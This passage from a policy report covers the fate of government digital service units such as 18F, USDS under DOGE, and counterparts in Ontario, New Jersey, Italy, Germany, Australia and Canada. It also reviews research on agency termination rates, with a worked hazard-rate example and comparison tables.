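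18F was easier to close because it was a separate unit. In an ordinary federal layoff, staff compete for the remaining jobs within a defined part of the agency, and those with longer service can displace others. According to the appeal, GSA defined that part as 18F alone and then abolished every job in it, leaving staff no jobs to compete for. Within about thirty days, GSA's purchasing arm was advertising jobs much like the old ones.

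The appeal was still pending on the first anniversary of the closure, according to a statement by former staff of 18F (2026). It is before the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal employees' complaints. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed to take over layoff appeals from the board, arguing in *Reduction in Force Appeals* that this would be more efficient. The former staff accuse OPM, among other bodies, of targeting them.

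### The takeover of USDS

Trump at first described DOGE as an advisory effort outside the government, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs order setting up DOGE with a focus on government tech* (2025). The order he signed on 20 January instead put it inside the US Digital Service (USDS), which was "publicly renamed" the United States DOGE Service and so kept its initials (White House, 2025).

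The best account of what the order did is *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (August 2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The order moved USDS out of OMB and made it a free-standing part of the president's office. It also created the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization inside USDS, with the same administrator and an end date of 4 July 2026. It required every agency to set up a DOGE team of at least four people to work with USDS. Later orders gave these teams a role in layoffs, deregulation and contract cancellations.

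Taking over USDS had practical advantages. It was already in the White House, it knew how to recruit technologists quickly, and agencies were used to having its people work inside them. It had no statute of its own, as Amy Gleason, its acting administrator from February 2025, later confirmed to a court. Its authority under Obama had come from its closeness to the president, which also made it useful to Trump.

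The existing staff had to interview again for their own jobs. *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they heard at a meeting in the first weeks that "the agency you joined no longer exists". On 14 February, an email from an anonymous DOGE account dismissed dozens of them. Later that month, another 21 resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to "dismantle critical public services".

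One of the dismissed employees told Goldman that USDS lost a third of its staff that day. Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* cites a nonprofit's figure of 40 people, which would be less than a fifth of a staff of over 200. The two accounts are consistent if the employee meant only USDS's technologists. GAO identified 127 people with the title of digital services expert or consultant, and a third of that is about 42.

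After that, USDS shrank further, then began to recover. Chase Ausley, one of its directors, said it had about 90 staff by April 2026 and expected to reach nearly 100 within a month or so, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026).

| Date | USDS staff | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 230 | USDS's own report, cited by GAO |
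| July 2025 | About 25 | One anonymous source of Nextgov/FCW |
| January 2026 | About 70 | A LinkedIn post, cited by Nextgov/FCW |
| April 2026 | About 90 | Ausley, speaking to FedScoop |

Only the first of these is an official count, and the July figure is one person's estimate. The administration has also reported 49 full-time equivalents for fiscal year 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since 200 people working from October to January would alone account for about 60. The 49 may leave out the months before the renaming, or people whom other agencies paid.

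Despite the recovery in staff numbers, GAO found that only 20 of the 127 digital experts and consultants were still in their posts in mid-January 2026. Most of the roughly 70 people working there at the time were therefore probably new.

Their employer had been renamed, but their work had changed less. One person familiar with the original unit and the temporary organisation told Nextgov/FCW that the two had little to do with each other. The original unit kept its two-year terms and continued to help agencies with technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government*. When FedScoop asked Ausley whether layoffs and contract cuts were still part of the mission, Ausley said USDS was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies".

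Ausley and Gleason have an interest in saying so because they are trying to recruit. A former USDS engineer told Nextgov/FCW that the unit might still be working on the old projects, but "this is a different organization". Agencies that had relied on USDS struggled to staff their projects in the first half of 2025. USDS has thus kept some of its original function but lost most of its experienced people.

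### What ended on 4 July 2026

According to GAO, the order ended only the temporary organisation and set no end date for USDS, so USDS and the DOGE staff inside agencies could continue some of the same initiatives. Some headlines nonetheless announced the end of DOGE as a whole when the temporary organisation reached its end date. Mion (2026), in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, reported that DOGE had formally shut down.

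Reports disagree about funding, perhaps for the same reason. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) says that the White House's April budget proposal sought $35 million for the US DOGE Service. *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (WTOP News, 2026) says that the proposed budget had no funding for DOGE, and a Republican congressman remarked at a hearing that it looked "pretty much eliminated". The most likely explanation is that the $35 million was for the permanent unit and the temporary one was to get nothing.

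In July 2026 USDS was still inviting applications, and House appropriators had told its administrator to report quarterly on hires and transfers. Bogardus and Waldman conclude that USDS "appears here to stay". But it still rests on an executive order and has rivals inside the government. The National Design Studio, another temporary body, redesigns government websites, and the US Tech Force is recruiting 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for two-year stints.

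Outsiders have few ways to check what USDS does now. The president's office did not reply to GAO's requests for interviews, and by late July 2026 ten agencies had not supplied the information GAO had requested. The permanent unit still existed, but the Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics programmes across the executive branch, told GAO that it had no plans to review USDS's programme in the next four years because the temporary organisation had ended.

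### Which products survived

| Product | Built by or with | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Login.gov, a shared login service | 18F | Run by TTS in April 2025 |
| Cloud.gov, a hosting platform that absorbed Federalist | 18F | Run by TTS in April 2025 |
| US Web Design System, a toolkit for government websites | 18F | Run by TTS in April 2025 |
| 18F's guides to engineering and buying software | 18F | Former staff saved and republished them |
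| Direct File, a free way to file taxes online | 18F, for the tax agency | Ended |
| Online passport renewal | USDS | Among the 2025 work that Gleason cited in January 2026 |
| Veterans' benefits services | USDS | Among the 2025 work that Gleason cited in January 2026 |
| Software for tracking diseases | USDS, for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Lost nearly all of one USDS team in February 2025 |

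The products that 18F had already handed over to TTS did best because, according to GSA, closing 18F affected no other TTS programme. 18F had not handed over its guides, but they were public documents, so former staff could put them on their own 18F website.

Direct File also belonged to another agency, the Internal Revenue Service, and it expanded from 12 states in 2024 to 25 in 2025. But 18F's political opponents singled it out, and the post that Musk shared in February 2025 named it as an example of what was wrong with the unit. Handing a product to another agency protected it when 18F closed, but could not protect it from an administration that objected to the product itself.

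USDS lost people abruptly. Itir Cole, who worked on the disease-tracking software, wrote that nearly the whole team lost their jobs and computer access on the same day, without time to hand over their responsibilities. Another employee told Goldman about finishing a different agency's project alone after DOGE had fired the rest of the team.

### The lessons Eaves and Hartley draw

Hillary Hartley helped found 18F, so she and Eaves are hardly neutral about its value. But they are frank about its failures and draw five lessons from its history.

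Governments need staff who understand the technology they buy. They should also keep the ability to build some of it themselves, partly because this strengthens their position with suppliers. 18F's products support this view, although Eaves and Hartley admit that Login.gov's record was mixed.

Their third lesson is that cost recovery limits what a unit can do, so a unit needs some core funding and a mandate from its department. Horne reached a similar conclusion in 2017, after finding that 18F could not cover its costs with fees. Core funding would have let 18F choose its projects by need, but it probably would not have saved the unit in 2025, because GSA's leaders could have cut that money too.

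Eaves and Hartley also argue that digital teams need champions at the highest level, and that 18F became vulnerable when its support declined. This theory fits 18F better than USDS. USDS had more powerful backing from the beginning, but its place in the White House put it under the next president's direct control.

The last lesson is to spread digital experts across agencies instead of keeping them in one team. Eaves and Hartley suggest that the skills 18F passed on to other agencies may be its most lasting effect. Spreading the experts out would have made them harder to dismiss with a single email, but it would have protected them only partly, because the government also shed technologists from many other agencies in 2025.

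## What happened to digital units in other governments?

GDS, 18F and USDS all began without a statute, so their histories cannot show whether a statute would have protected them. Some other governments set up their units differently. Ontario passed a law to support its digital unit, and New Jersey passed one that made its unit permanent. Italy's temporary team planned its own handover to a permanent body, and Germany put its technologists in a state-owned company. Australia and Canada stayed closer to the British model.

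### Ontario's unit and the law behind it

The Canadian province of Ontario launched the Ontario Digital Service (ODS) in 2017, under the Liberal premier Kathleen Wynne. In *The End of the Ontario Digital Service and What it Means*, a Think Digital podcast episode with several of the unit's founders, former Wynne adviser Karim Bardeesy recalls that the government had a large deficit and wanted cheaper, better services. It kept ODS separate from the ministries so that the unit would not become "captive" to their habits.

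The Ontario Digital Service (ODS) started with more authority than most such units. Hillary Hartley, whom the province recruited from 18F, held the rank of deputy minister and answered to Ontario's top civil servant. This let her quickly approve hiring and spending for a staff of about 50, according to *Once unstoppable, government digital service reform hits a wall in Canada* (Reevely, 2024). ODS also grew out of the team that ran Ontario.ca, the province's main website, which gave it some influence over every ministry.

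In 2018, Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives decisively defeated Wynne's party. Hartley suspects that people expected her to leave too, but she told Reevely, "I never felt like I was at risk." One of the new government's first acts was to commission a spending review from the consulting firm EY, which recommended a "digital-first" approach, giving Ford's ministers their own reason to keep the unit.

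A year later they put some of its authority into law. According to Public Digital's *Thank you Hillary* (2020), by a consultancy that had worked with ODS, drafting and passing the law took 70 days. The Government of Ontario's *Simpler, Faster, Better Services Act, 2019* works like this:

1. The responsible minister may appoint a deputy minister or another public servant as Chief Digital and Data Officer.
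2. The officer sets standards for digital services and for publishing data, subject to approval by a committee of ministers. The officer must also publish an action plan and review it at least every three years.
3. Ministries and other provincial bodies must comply with the standards and give the officer the information needed to do the job.
4. If the officer believes that one of them is not complying, the officer can tell it how to fix the problem and can report it to the committee.

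These powers are weaker than GDS's spending controls, because the officer cannot withhold money or stop a launch. They also belong to an individual rather than a unit. The Act does not mention ODS, provide staff or a budget, or require the minister to appoint anyone. The government could therefore break up ODS without amending the Act.

Hartley says ODS "basically moved every summer". It went from the cabinet office to the government services ministry, then to the provincial Treasury Board, the finance ministry, a small digital ministry and, after the 2022 election, back to government services. Hartley thinks it was strongest at the Treasury Board under Peter Bethlenfalvy, who took the unit along when Ford moved him to finance. By the end, ODS was a division under an assistant deputy minister, two management levels below where it had started, as Reevely reported in *Ontario government disbands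 remnants of Ontario Digital Service* (2024).

Before leaving in 2023, Hartley tried to find ODS a lasting home. Its last move put it beside the province's IT staff and ServiceOntario, which runs the province's service counters, and Hartley hoped the three would work closely together. About a year later, in March 2024, staff learned from memos that the ministry was dividing ODS among its other branches. According to one memo, this "completes the alignment of digital services into the broader ministry".

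The memo implies that ODS had done its job, but nobody who spoke to Reevely thought the work was complete. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Digitalization of Government Services by ServiceOntario* (2024), a more neutral source, reports that over five years the public completed only 33% of transactions online for nine of the busiest services, against a target of 50%. Of ServiceOntario's 784 sub-services, 404 had no online version. These figures show that plenty of work remained. ODS did not run these services, so the audit doesn't measure its performance, though the figures could also mean that seven years of ODS had changed less than its founders believe.

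ODS may also have had trouble proving its worth. It once persuaded a reluctant health ministry to add autocomplete to a database where doctors looked up prescription drugs, so they no longer had to type out long names. A former senior official told Reevely that the time this saved thousands of doctors and others does not appear in any official report.

The Act was still in force in November 2025, and an amendment to its list of organisations took effect three months after ODS closed. Some of the unit's function also seems to have survived. The Government of Ontario's *Published plans and annual reports 2024–2025* lists "Privacy, Archives, Digital, and Data" among the ministry's lines of business. But the order of events suggests that a statute is not enough to protect a unit. ODS survived its most dangerous election without a statute, then closed while the Act was in force, under the premier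 whose government had passed it.

### New Jersey's permanent authority

New Jersey's law protects the innovation office itself. Governor Phil Murphy created the state's Office of Innovation in 2018 to modernise services for residents and businesses. On 5 January 2026, about two weeks before leaving office, he signed a law turning it into the New Jersey Innovation Authority, within the Treasury Department. Route Fifty's *New Jersey's innovation office first to be enshrined in state law* (2026) describes it as the first team of its kind in any state cabinet to become permanent.

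The main practical effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that a governor can no longer simply get rid of New Jersey's digital unit. Doing so would require the legislature, whereas Ontario's government needed only internal memos to get rid of its unit.

The law has not yet had to protect the office, though, because Murphy's successor, Mikie Sherrill, belongs to the same party and supports it. *Murphy signs law creating New Jersey Innovation Authority* (Fazelpoor, 2026) reports that Sherrill also planned to keep its head, Dave Cole. A less friendly governor could still change the authority's direction. It has a 13-member board, and Mary Scott Nabers' *New Jersey establishes innovation authority to modernize services* (2026) reports that the governor appoints it. Some seats are reserved for holders of certain government posts and others for members of the public with relevant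 expertise, which limits the governor's choice a little. Even so, a governor who could not abolish the authority might be able to do to it roughly what Trump did to USDS.

### Italy's planned handover

Italy's Digital Transformation Team was designed to be temporary. In 2016, Prime Minister Matteo Renzi's government created the post of extraordinary commissioner for the digital agenda and appointed Diego Piacentini of Amazon to it. His team was part of the prime minister's office, formally the Presidency of the Council of Ministers. Renzi resigned that December, and Italy had changed prime minister twice by the time the team reported on its first two years in September 2018.

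Piacentini, in *La Trasformazione Digitale del Governo Italiano*, described the goal as an "operating system" for the country, meaning a set of shared components on which public bodies could build simpler services. That is a long job for a team with an end date. In its recommendations to the government, the Team per la Trasformazione Digitale, as the team is called in Italian, therefore proposed a handover in two steps:

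1. The government would extend the commissioner's office by a year, as the decree behind it allowed, though not necessarily with the same commissioner. The team would use the year to continue its projects and prepare the transition.
2. The government would create a permanent body, such as a department in the prime minister's office, with a minister or undersecretary in charge.

The Team per la Trasformazione Digitale wanted the department in the Presidency. Its *Strategy for the future of digital transformation* argued that the Presidency "must lead" because the changes concerned politics, culture and procedure before technology.

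Italy created both a department, the Dipartimento per la trasformazione digitale, and a state-owned company, PagoPA. The department has its own spending centre within the Presidency's budget, as its *Decreto di conferimento delega di gestione delle risorse finanziarie* shows. By 2023 it was paying for digital projects across the country. Butti (2023), the undersecretary then responsible for the department, told a parliamentary hearing that it helped public bodies apply through an online portal for vouchers, whose value depended on the body's type and size.

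PagoPA builds and runs shared platforms. On one of them, public bodies publish data services in a central catalogue, and other public bodies can ask to use them, which is close to what Piacentini meant by an operating system. PagoPA (2025), the company profile, traces the company's origin to the commissioner and the team. The two successors still work together. In March 2026, PagoPA was involved in three parts of Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan that the department was responsible for (PagoPA, 2026).

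The team's function has lasted through several governments, including Giorgia Meloni's, which had no part in founding it. The planned handover helped, but it probably isn't the only reason. The recovery plan also brought Italy a great deal of European money for digital projects, and any government would have needed somebody to spend it. The department's portal is called PA digitale 2026 because the plan ends that year, so the next few years will be a better test of whether the department can last without that money.

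ODS and Italy's digital team both arranged where their work would go before or around the time their founder left. Hartley moved ODS into an existing ministry, whose managers could then divide it up. Italy's team asked for a new department headed by a politician, and the country set up a separate company, with its own legal identity, for the platforms. It is much easier to show that the work survived this way than that the expertise did, because new people can keep an old platform running.

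### Germany's company

Germany's whole digital unit is a limited company, DigitalService, which is based in Berlin and belongs to the federal government. The job site Baito lists the company's founding year as 2020, when Angela Merkel was chancellor. Under the articles of association it adopted in December 2025 (DigitalService, 2025), its two purposes are to advise public bodies on software and develop it for them, and to train specialists for the public administration and help recruit them.

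The German company DigitalService has kept working through two changes of chancellor, to Olaf Scholz in 2021 and Friedrich Merz in 2025, and through changes to the ministries around it. Merz also created a new digital ministry. At its first anniversary in May 2026, the minister thanked Merz personally and said that neither the ministry nor its team would exist without him, according to Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 47-4* (2026). In September 2026, DigitalService said it was launching an online service for people who want to renounce an inheritance.

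A company can sign contracts and employ people in its own name, so it can keep operating when ministries are reorganized. But the government, as its owner and customer, can change the company's purpose or stop giving it work. No German government so far seems to have wanted to do either.

### Australia's conversion

Australia's Digital Transformation Office (DTO) changed course while its patron, Malcolm Turnbull, was at the height of his power. As communications minister, Turnbull had announced the office with the prime minister, Tony Abbott, in January 2015. In March, the Governor-General signed an order making it an executive agency, which the existing Public Service Act allowed, so it needed no statute of its own. iTnews' *Turnbull nabs UK govt digital guru as DTO chief* put its funding at $250 million and its staff at around 100. Its first chief executive, Paul Shetler, came from GDS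 and started in July.

In September 2015 Turnbull replaced Abbott as prime minister. Within a week the DTO had moved with him into the prime minister's portfolio, according to the timeline in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Annual Report 2016–17*. The DTO then had about as much political support as a digital unit could hope for.

Thirteen months later, in October 2016, the government turned the DTO into the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which was nominally a promotion. iTnews' *DTO to be reborn as a full-grown agency* reports that the DTA took over the finance department's last IT functions and would spend more time examining other agencies' IT operations. Angus Taylor, the assistant minister in charge, paired the announcement with what the article calls a "peace offering" to the public service. Shetler lost the top job and became chief digital officer under an interim chief executive,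 Nerida O'Loughlin, who was an experienced public servant.

Shetler resigned less than six weeks after taking the new post. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Media Statement* (2016) praised his work. Burton's *Down one digital evangelist* (2016) is less diplomatic, saying that O'Loughlin's appointment had "effectively pulled the rug" from under Shetler's freewheeling way of developing services. It also describes a move to a more strategic role and a withdrawal of resources to Canberra, the capital.

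The unit was given a wider remit, but the person hired to run it left and it lost much of its original emphasis on building things. In this report's terms, the change was a mild takeover. Turnbull, the unit's patron, stayed in office until 2018, so the change cannot be explained in the usual way, by a patron's departure.

### Canada's two moves

The Canadian Digital Service (CDS) began with less power than ODS and has lasted longer. Boots (2026) recalls a team of five in September 2016 in *I hoped the system would have had more capacity for institutional reform*. Justin Trudeau's government formally launched the unit in 2017 inside the Treasury Board Secretariat, several levels down from the top. Boots, a former member, once described it as "all carrots, no sticks" because it could offer departments help but could not make them accept it. It therefore concentrated on shared tools that departments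 could adopt by themselves, such as GC Notify, which sends confirmations by email or text message.

In July 2023 Trudeau moved CDS to the employment department, which handles many federal benefits. The move required very little legal work. The Canada Gazette's *Order Transferring from the Treasury Board Secretariat to the Department of Employment* (2023) is one sentence long and was issued on the prime minister's recommendation under a general law on rearranging the public service. Ryan Androsoff, who helped set up CDS, worried that it would lose its government-wide perspective, and told Reevely in 2024 that such units need a committed minister.

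The Canadian Digital Service (CDS) appears to have done better since then than Androsoff feared. It had about 130 people when Boots left in 2023 and 214 by 2026, a year after Mark Carney, from the same party, replaced Trudeau. *Powered by CDS*, its annual report for 2025–26, says that 98% of medium and large departments and agencies use at least one of its products or services. A department could meet that standard by sending a few emails through GC Notify. A better indication is that 36 of the 76 departments and agencies using its products or services used five or more.

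CDS also had more balanced funding than 18F. It had an operating budget of C$33.4 million and recovered another C$28.3 million from departments, mainly for systems that let people sign in to government services. According to the annual report, stable core funding gives product teams the continuity they need.

But success did not keep CDS independent. In September 2026 Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada, led by a former Google executive, Patrick Pichette. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026) lists CDS among the parts the new organisation will bring together. By far the largest part is probably Shared Services Canada, the government's central IT provider, which had about 8,000 people in 2021. Boots quotes a friend who compared the merger to adding a pint of water to an ocean. Boots still thinks uniting the government's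 scattered IT organisations is a promising step, but wonders whether the reformers' culture or the older one will prevail.

The new organisation has money and may soon have a basis in law. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the November budget included C$1 billion over five years for IT projects, while the government is cutting the public service by 10%. *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the bill to establish the organisation in law had passed first reading by the end of the month. First reading only formally introduces a bill, so Parliament has yet to debate it. If the bill passes, it will protect the larger organisation, but not necessarily CDS as a distinct team inside it.

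The table compares the six units. A dash means that no reliable figure is available.

| Unit | Founded | Legal basis | Staff and money | Changes of leader | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario Digital Service | 2017, under Kathleen Wynne | Government decision; a 2019 Act covered standards and an officer, but not the unit | About 50 staff early on | Wynne to Doug Ford, 2018 | Broken up in March 2024; Act in force in November 2025 |
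| New Jersey Office of Innovation | 2018, by Phil Murphy | Governor's decision; statute since January 2026 | — | Murphy to Mikie Sherrill, January 2026 | Permanent authority within the Treasury Department |
| Italy's Digital Transformation Team | 2016, under Matteo Renzi | Decree with a time limit | — | Two by September 2018, and more since | Work continues in a department and a state-owned company |
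| Germany's DigitalService | 2020, under Angela Merkel | Company owned by the federal government | — | Merkel to Olaf Scholz, 2021; Scholz to Friedrich Merz, 2025 | Still launching services in September 2026 |
| Australia's Digital Transformation Office | 2015, by Malcolm Turnbull and Tony Abbott | Order under an existing Act | Around 100 staff; A$250 million | Abbott to Turnbull, September 2015 | Became the Digital Transformation Agency in October 2016 |
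| Canadian Digital Service | 2017, under Justin Trudeau | Government decision | 214 staff in 2026; C$33.4 million, plus C$28.3 million from departments | Trudeau to Mark Carney, 2025 | Joining Digital Transformation Canada, with a bill before Parliament |

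## What decides whether a unit's mandate survives a change of leader?

No single feature decides whether a unit's mandate survives. Political scientists have found that government agencies end far more often than people used to think. In the United States, an agency is at greater risk under a president from the opposing party, and at roughly half the risk if a statute created it. The digital units follow this pattern only loosely. Six of the nine still existed when another party took over the government, and all six survived the first such change. Most of their break-ups and mergers happened at other times, under leaders who had no obvious objection to them.

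### How often do government agencies end?

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) tested the traditional view that agencies almost never die by comparing the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that only 27 of Kaufman's 421 agencies, or 6%, had ended. That figure understates how often agencies end, because many of the 421 opened after 1923 and were on the list only because they still existed in 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) gives a fairer figure by counting only the agencies that existed in 1923, 15% of which had gone by 1973.

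The true share of agencies that closed is probably higher than 15%. Kaufman compared two years, so he missed short-lived agencies, such as one that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. His sample also came from executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones. Kaufman admitted that the selection favoured continuity.

Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their founding. The list, drawn from the *United States Government Manual*, covers 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and excludes advisory bodies and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis's article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

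These numbers depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as surviving if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. It had ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that rule, the Government Digital Service (GDS) has survived. Boin and colleagues also count a split or a merger as an ending, so by their rule GDS ended in 2021, when the government divided it in two. The US Digital Service (USDS) is still hiring, but Lewis would probably have counted it as ended because its name, its place in the White House and its purpose all changed on a single day in 2025.

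An agency's work often continues after the agency ends. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The studies measure how long organisations last, so they provide much less evidence about how long the work continues.

### The hazard rate, with a worked example

Counting how many agencies have ended is a poor measure of risk, because an agency founded in 1990 has had less time to end than one founded in 1950. The later studies instead use the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency that still exists at the start of a period ends during it.

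Suppose 100 units each have a hazard rate of 5% a year. About five end in the first year, leaving 95, and 5% of those end in the second, leaving about 90. After ten years about 60% are left (0.95^10). Half are gone after about thirteen and a half years, even though the hazard rate stays at 5% throughout.

Now suppose that there are elections in the fourth and eighth years, and that the risk doubles to 10% in each. The share left after ten years is the product of eight ordinary years and two dangerous ones:

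0.95⁸ × 0.90² ≈ 0.54

Doubling the risk in election years ends about six more units in every hundred. Although elections get most of the attention, about two-thirds of all endings still happen in ordinary years, because a small yearly risk can add up over a decade.

### What raises the risk in the United States

Lewis split the life of every agency into calendar years, 6,550 in all. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995, supplied 23 of them. A statistical model then estimated how much each circumstance multiplied the hazard rate, compared with other agencies of the same age. The main results were:

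- Under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began, the hazard rate was about 67% higher.
- When one party held both the presidency and Congress, it was about twice as high as under divided government.
- For agencies with a statute, it was about half that of agencies founded by executive action.
- Having a separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference.

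The risk was highest when control of both branches passed from one party to the other. Lewis estimates that this more than tripled the hazard rate. A change of majority in the House of Representatives had little effect on its own.

To see how large these effects are, take the imaginary units with a 5% risk and apply Lewis's multipliers to them.

| Risk over ten years | Share of units left |
|---|---|
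| 5% every year | 60% |
| 5%, doubling in two election years | 54% |
| 5%, but 67% higher during one four-year term | 52% |
| 2.5% every year, for units with a statute | 78% |
| 2.5%, but 67% higher during one four-year term | 72% |

In this example, a unit that has a statute and spends four years under an opposing president is still more likely to survive than a unit that has no statute and never faces an opposing president. But an agency that can get a bill through Congress probably already has more supporters, so some of the protection may come from them and not from the statute.

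By these measures, 18F and USDS faced about the same risk in 2017 as in 2025. In both years a Republican president took office with a Republican Congress, but the units survived only the first transition. The model describes average risks, so it allows for different outcomes in the two years but cannot explain them.

### Are young agencies the most vulnerable?

Two older theories differ on how an agency's risk changes with age. In one, agencies gather allies over time, so the risk is highest at the start and then falls. In the other, founders protect a new agency well but their coalition gradually breaks up, so the risk rises.

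Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, propose a third pattern, based on how politicians learn:

1. Politicians create an agency without knowing how competent or how loyal it will be.
2. Most of what they learn comes from rare bad events, such as a scandal or a public failure.
3. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until the losses they expect from keeping it exceed the cost of closing it plus the value of waiting for more evidence.
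4. A bad agency reaches this point after some years, while a good one may never reach it.

If this is right, the hazard rate should start near zero, rise to a peak and then fall as the worst agencies disappear. Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a cleaned-up version of Lewis's data that left out agencies meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 (57%) had ended. The hazard rate rose, peaked at about five years and then fell.

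The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that agencies are most vulnerable in their first year, but the year of peak risk is uncertain. The risk in the second year was statistically indistinguishable from the risk in the fifth, two of the models put the peak somewhere between years five and twelve, and the article's conclusion puts it at year twelve.

The digital units seem to fit this pattern. 18F was almost eleven when it closed, USDS was ten at its takeover, GDS was about ten when it split, and the Ontario Digital Service (ODS) was about seven when its ministry divided it up. The exception is Australia's Digital Transformation Office, which lasted less than two years. But the oldest of these units is only fifteen, so almost any ending would have fallen close to such a broad peak.

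Carpenter and Lewis did not check whether closures followed failures, and the history of 18F suggests they need not. 18F survived its worst official findings in 2016 and 2017, then closed after it had won back some of its clients' trust.

Their results also suggest that a body that is harder to undo on paper is not always safer. Agencies founded by a president's executive order had the highest hazard rate. The rate was about 65% lower for agencies with a statute, as one would expect, but it was also about 30% lower for agencies that a department had set up by its own order, although more people can reverse a department's decision. The evidence for the second difference is weaker. One possible reason for it is that new presidents pay less attention to what departments have set up for themselves.

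### Can designers make an agency last?

In later work, Lewis found that agencies lasted longer when their design protected them from presidential interference, for instance by placing them outside existing departments and giving their leaders fixed terms. Boin and colleagues tested this on the 63 federal organisations that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. All of them began under the same president, with the same party controlling Congress and during the same economic crisis, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of their design.

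Only 16 of the 63 still existed in 2007, and just over half had not lived longer than twelve years. Several design features mattered, but their effects reversed as the organisations aged:

- Independence from other parts of government increased the risk at first, and reduced it after about five and a half years.
- A board or commission at the top increased the risk at first, and reduced it after about six and a half years.
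- Closeness to the president reduced the risk at first, and increased it after about four and a half years.

The result for closeness is the least reliable, because it changed when the study coded organisations' locations differently. Organisations that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other features. A fixed end date also made no significant difference to how long organisations lasted, and some outlasted theirs.

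Boin and colleagues conclude that there is "no silver bullet" and that designers should aim for an organisation that can adapt. The first conclusion follows from their results, but the second is more of a suggestion, because the study did not measure how well the organisations adapted.

Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83% of the New Deal organisations that did not survive, although Democrats had founded all of them. Some had been set up to deal with an emergency that had passed, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that an agency is safe while its founders' party is in power.

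### Is Britain different?

A British government usually controls Parliament, so it faces fewer obstacles to ending agencies than an American president does. Even so, *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) found no measurable link between a British body's survival and whether the government in power was politically close to the one that had founded it. The study covered 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. Greasley and Hanretty had expected changes of party to end many agencies.

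The study offers three possible reasons. British governments may not design agencies to constrain their successors, so their successors have less to undo. The two main parties may hold back because each expects the other to retaliate. Or agencies may adjust to a new government just enough to avoid closure. The study doesn't show which reason is right, but the last would mean that some agencies keep their name by giving up part of their independence.

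A body's purpose mattered more than party. Regulators had about half the risk of closure of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty argue that closing a regulator signals to investors that the government may go back on its commitments, which gives governments a reason to keep regulators open.

*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers executive agencies, which carry out tasks for departments, from 1989 to 2012. The study found that ministers tended to end agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to end, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

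The two British results can both be true, because they concern different kinds of body and turnover. A new minister from the same party may want to make a mark just as much as one from the opposition. The finding about performance is harder to reconcile with Carpenter and Lewis, whose theory depends on politicians learning which agencies are bad. Perhaps ministers ignore routine targets but react to public disasters, which a study of targets would not detect.

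The yearly rates in the table below are averages, calculated by dividing the number of endings by the total years the bodies existed. They are only roughly comparable because the studies define endings differently.

| Study | Bodies | Ended | Average ending rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 15% | About 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies founded 1946–97 | 59% | 3.8% |
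| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same agencies | 57% | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 58% | 7.4% |

The British rate is the highest partly because Greasley and Hanretty count mergers, splits and replacements as endings, and because their sample includes many small advisory committees.

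### When the digital units were in danger

The next table separates the first time another party took over the government from the first time someone closed, converted, split or merged the unit without the unit having planned it.

| Unit | First takeover of government by another party | What happened to the unit | First unplanned ending or reorganisation | In power at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
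| GDS | 2024 | Moved, then regained its spending controls | Split in 2021 | The Conservatives, who had founded it |
| 18F | 2017 | Survived | Closed in 2025 | An opposing president |
| USDS | 2017 | Survived | Taken over in 2025 | An opposing president |
| Ontario Digital Service | 2018 | Survived, with a supporting law a year later | Broken up in 2024 | The premier whose government had passed the law |
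| Italy's Digital Transformation Team | 2018 | Survived until its planned handover | None | — |
| Germany's DigitalService | 2021 | Survived | None | — |
| Australia's Digital Transformation Office | None before its conversion | — | Converted in 2016 | Its own patron |
| Canadian Digital Service | None yet | — | Merger announced in 2026 | The party that had founded it |
| New Jersey's innovation office | None yet | — | None | — |

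Only two of the six unplanned events followed the arrival of an opposing leader. This is closer to the New Deal pattern than to the one Lewis found, though the sample is tiny.

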